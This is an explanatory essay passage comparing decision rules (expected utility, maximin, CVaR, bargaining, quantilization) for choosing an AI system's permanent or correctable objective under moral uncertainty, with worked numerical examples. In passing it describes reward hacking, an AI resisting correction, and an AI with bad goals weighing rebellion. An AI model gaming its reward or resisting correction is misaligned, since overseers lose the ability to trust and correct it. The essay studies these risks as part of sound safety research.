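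A related rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on an account is how far it falls short of the best option on that account. A's largest regret is 170 and B's is 40, so the rule picks B. The choice no longer depends on where the zeros are, but it still depends on the scales, and the rule still ignores credences. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this rule to train AI systems against the hardest situations an adversary could choose. The paper proves that a system trained this way will not pursue the wrong goal, but the proof covers only a set of situations specified in advance.

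In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use maximin to reduce reward hacking, where a system scores highly on its measure without doing what its designers wanted. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the measure under a reference policy, which is a known way of behaving. They train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards.

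In effect, the system receives r times its measured reward, minus √(1 − r²) times a penalty for departing from the reference policy. If r is 0.9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.44. If r is 0.4, they are 0.4 and 0.92, so the system stays much closer to familiar behaviour. In five test environments, including traffic control and pandemic policy, this method gave better worst-case results than an earlier one.

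The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set and the system takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r. They could try several settings of r in their experiments and compare the results, but designers who fix a system's values permanently could not.

### Averaging over the worst tail

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between maximin and expected utility. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) defines it as the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. A's worst 20% is split equally between −150, under the freedom account, and 40, under the desire account, so it averages −55. B's worst 20% is split equally between 20 and 50 and averages 35, so B ranks higher under CVaR.

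If the tail covers all the probability, CVaR is the same as expected utility and picks A. In this example, it picks B for any tail below 90%. The designers therefore have to choose the tail's width, and they ignore outcomes outside it. With a 20% tail, raising A's happiness score from 100 to a million would make no difference.

The rule also depends on having the right credences, since they determine what is in the tail. If the designers use the worst 50% and the credences in the table, B wins by 46 to 14. If they overlook the freedom account and give the other two accounts credences of two thirds and one third, A wins by 60 to about 53, and the rule fails to protect them from the disaster they overlooked.

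*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) found this problem in a simulated driving task, where an agent plans a route from fixed data and a shortcut leads through a hazard that rarely appears in the data. An agent with a single estimate of the crash probability took the shortcut while the data were scarce, even though it used CVaR. An agent with a set of possible probabilities stayed safe throughout. Similarly, if our designers allow any credence from 0 to 10% for the freedom account and judge each objective by its lowest tail average, they choose B. But they can do this only if they have thought of the account.

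### Bargaining between accounts

Another approach treats the accounts as parties to a negotiation. A commenter under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* mentions Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, in which each account gets delegates in proportion to its credence. Under simple majority voting, the happiness delegates hold 60% of the seats and can choose A every time, so the parliament needs some way to make them bargain.

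One standard bargaining rule compares each option with a fallback, the result if there is no agreement. It raises each party's gain over the fallback to the power of the credence in that party's account, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the highest product. If the fallback is worth 0 on every account, the rule excludes A, because A would leave the freedom delegates worse off than no deal, and so it picks B. Doubling an account's scores multiplies every product by the same factor, so the designers don't need an exchange rate between happiness and freedom.

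The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose that without a deal the parliament draws lots, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. The happiness delegates then expect 84 and have no reason to accept 60 from B, while the other delegates have no reason to accept A. The lottery goes ahead, and A probably wins. But with the fallback of 0, the freedom delegates could block A even if the credence in their account were one in a million. None of the three accounts determines which fallback is right.

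### Choosing at random from a trusted range

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization as a safer alternative to maximizing. Her example of the risk of maximizing, in the abstract included in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market, whose goal gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A quantilizer starts with a range of options its designers trust, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction.

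Suppose the trusted range gives A a probability of 2% and B 98%. The top tenth by expected utility contains all of A's 2% and 8% from B, so the quantilizer picks A with 20% probability and B with 80%. Keeping the top tenth cannot make an option more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted range.

In the example of the three answers, sampling from the top half of the usual answers gives an average quality of 0.88, compared with 0.743 for the usual answers and 0.4 for the maximizer. Sampling from the top 5% gives only 0.7, because the bad answer makes up two fifths of that 5%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a more general result, that optimizing harder eventually lowers the expected true value if extreme errors in the measure are common enough compared with extreme true values.

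*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap in which one is rotten. It also asks where trusted ranges come from and how to decide how much risk is acceptable. Both questions are hard to answer for a choice without precedent.

Choosing at random also helps less when there is only one draw. Across a hundred systems, about twenty would pursue A, but a single permanent system has a 20% chance of imposing A on everyone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a limit on the losses of an agent that chooses at random among states with high observed rewards and then stays there. But in the proof the agent visits every state before choosing, and a group about to fix an AI system's values can't try out each future first.

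### Caution inside expected utility

Defenders of expected utility can accept most of these worries without changing the rule. Armstrong's later post argues that any good reason for using a cautious rule is also a reason to improve the mixture. If the designers choose maximin because they may have underrated the freedom account, they should raise its credence. If they think −150 understates how bad a loss of freedom would be, they should lower the score. If they are averse to risk in value itself, they can use a concave utility function. (Risk-weighted theory, which treats caution as a separate factor, also favours B, by 47.9 to 25.5 with r(p) = p².)

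Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how close the two approaches can be. They study reward models, programs that score a language model's answers in place of human judges and are sometimes wrong. In one of their derivations, an imaginary adversary may shift probability towards low rewards but pays more the further it departs from the original credences. The resulting score for an option is

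−β × ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain reward and β sets how expensive the shifts are. As β grows, the score approaches the ordinary average, and as β shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst case. Applied to the three accounts, a β of 1,000 favours A by 54.1 to 52.9, and a β of 100 favours B by 52.2 to 13.9.

This formula ranks options exactly as an expected-utility maximizer with the utility function −e^(−r/β) would, so at least this kind of worst-case reasoning is equivalent to ordinary risk aversion. Hahami and colleagues stress that the formula works only if the stated uncertainty matches the real uncertainty, and they suggest CVaR for distributions with heavy tails. They also note that reward models can share the same errors, in which case comparing them gives little protection.

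Designers can also make the system itself cautious, in case its objective is wrong. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained language models to be risk-averse about their own resources. For example, an agent with utility −e^(−x/50), where x is its resources, values an even chance of 100 units or nothing only as much as a certain 28 units or so. An AI system with bad goals might then prefer a deal with humans to a risky rebellion. The models learned this risk aversion from a written description of the intended character. They did about as well as models trained directly on the test questions, and in two of four cases they generalized better to new situations. This training could limit the damage from a badly chosen objective, but it doesn't help designers choose a good one.

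The list of options matters most. Waiting was valuable in the previous section because people could learn before committing, and a correctable objective gives them the same advantage after the system is running. Suppose objective C lets people replace the system's values later. They find out which account is right and install whichever of A and B is better on that account, but replacing the values lowers the score by 5. C then scores 95, 45 and 15.

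| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 57 | 53 | 72 | C |
| Maximin (worst score) | −150 | 20 | 15 | B |
| CVaR (average of worst 20%) | −55 | 35 | 30 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 170 | 40 | 5 | C |
| Bargaining with a fallback of 0 | blocked | 50.9 | 63.1 | C |

Maximin and CVaR favour the permanent compromise because correction loses 5 in the bad cases, and they give no weight to the 35 that C gains over B if the happiness account is right. C also breaks the deadlock in the parliament that draws lots, because every delegate prefers it to the lottery. This supports expected utility over the two most cautious rules, at least if people can learn which account is right.

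Designers would still have to make the system accept correction. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that AI systems should be uncertain about human values, because treating an objective as fully specified leads to misalignment. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes instead giving obedience to a shutdown instruction absolute priority over helping with a task. This priority has the same structure as the rule of avoiding ruin at any odds, but its advantage here is practical, because designers can specify "shut down when told to" far more easily than a complete morality.

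### When is it safe to maximize the mixture?

In a 2019 post, Armstrong asks when designers can safely maximize a mixture of accounts of value that nobody will be able to correct. In his example, a robot can stand on a left square, a right square or one in between. It has a credence of 50.1% that only time on the left square is valuable and 49.9% that only time on the right square is. To maximize expected value, it goes left and stays there forever. This looks like Goodhart's law, because such a small difference in credence determines where the robot spends all its time.

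But Armstrong argues that the policy is reasonable. Someone who cared only about the right square, and didn't yet know which square would get the higher credence, would prefer this policy to one that made the robot waste turns in the middle going back and forth. He thinks we fear such results because we know things about our values that the example leaves out, and he gives four conditions under which we need not be unduly afraid.

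The system must maximize the whole mixture, not just the most likely account. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A still scores higher on the happiness account alone, but on the mixture B scores 45 and A scores 7.

The right account must also be on the list, and its credence must not be unfairly low. Without the freedom account, A wins by 80 to about 57. Armstrong considers this condition the hardest to meet, because the right account is probably complicated and learning methods tend to favour simple ones.

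The accounts must be on comparable scales, so that the system doesn't put all its effort into whichever one is easiest to score highly on.

Finally, if an account has diminishing returns, the mixture must include them. Armstrong thinks a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun would be worse than an ideal one. If each turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, his robot keeps returning to both squares, however small the credence in either account. If accounting for diminishing returns raises B's happiness score in the table from 60 to 77, B scores higher overall, by about 63 to 57.

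If some conditions fail, the damage depends on whether the accounts allow a compromise. Suppose the robot can also reach a square worth 0.7 per turn on the left account and 0.5 on the right one. It goes there because the expected reward is about 0.6 rather than 0.501. If the square is instead worth 1.5 on the left account and −0.1 on the right one, the robot still goes there, but it harms what the right account values.

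### Getting it right at the first attempt

Demski doubts that a mixture can solve the problem. Each account on the list is an imperfect measure, and so is their average. The average may be better than the individual accounts, but he sees no reason to expect it to remain a good measure under unlimited optimization.

He also points out that an account's credence determines the rate at which a system trades it against the others, not the share of the future it will get. A system with equal credences in paperclips and staples has no reason to make some of each if making only one is more efficient. Demski thinks that, without further assumptions, the correct account needs a credence above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. A commenter who appears to be Armstrong replies that this holds only if value rises roughly in a straight line with resources. If losing some essential feature would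 be disastrous, even a modest credence offers protection, but the designers have to know that and include it.

Demski agrees that maximizing expected utility would be best if the probabilities captured everything the designers were unsure about, but the world is much more complicated than any list they could write down. The designers can use expected-utility theory to choose among options once they have credences and scores, but they have to supply all three themselves. If the objective is permanent, they must get them right on the first attempt.

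The cautious rules don't remove that burden. Maximin needs a complete list of accounts, CVaR needs good credences, bargaining needs a suitable fallback, and quantilization needs a trustworthy range of options. A correctable objective places less of the burden on the designers, because people can later add an account they missed. Commenting on Armstrong's 2019 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that Armstrong assumes nobody can learn more about the true reward. If people can learn more, Shah thinks settling on the current mixture is almost always worse than doing so.

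Correction could still fail, because people might learn nothing or the system might resist them. If failure left objective A in place, with the loss of 5, C would beat A as long as correction had more than a 25% chance of working. If failure left a future worth 0 on every account, that chance would have to exceed 79%.
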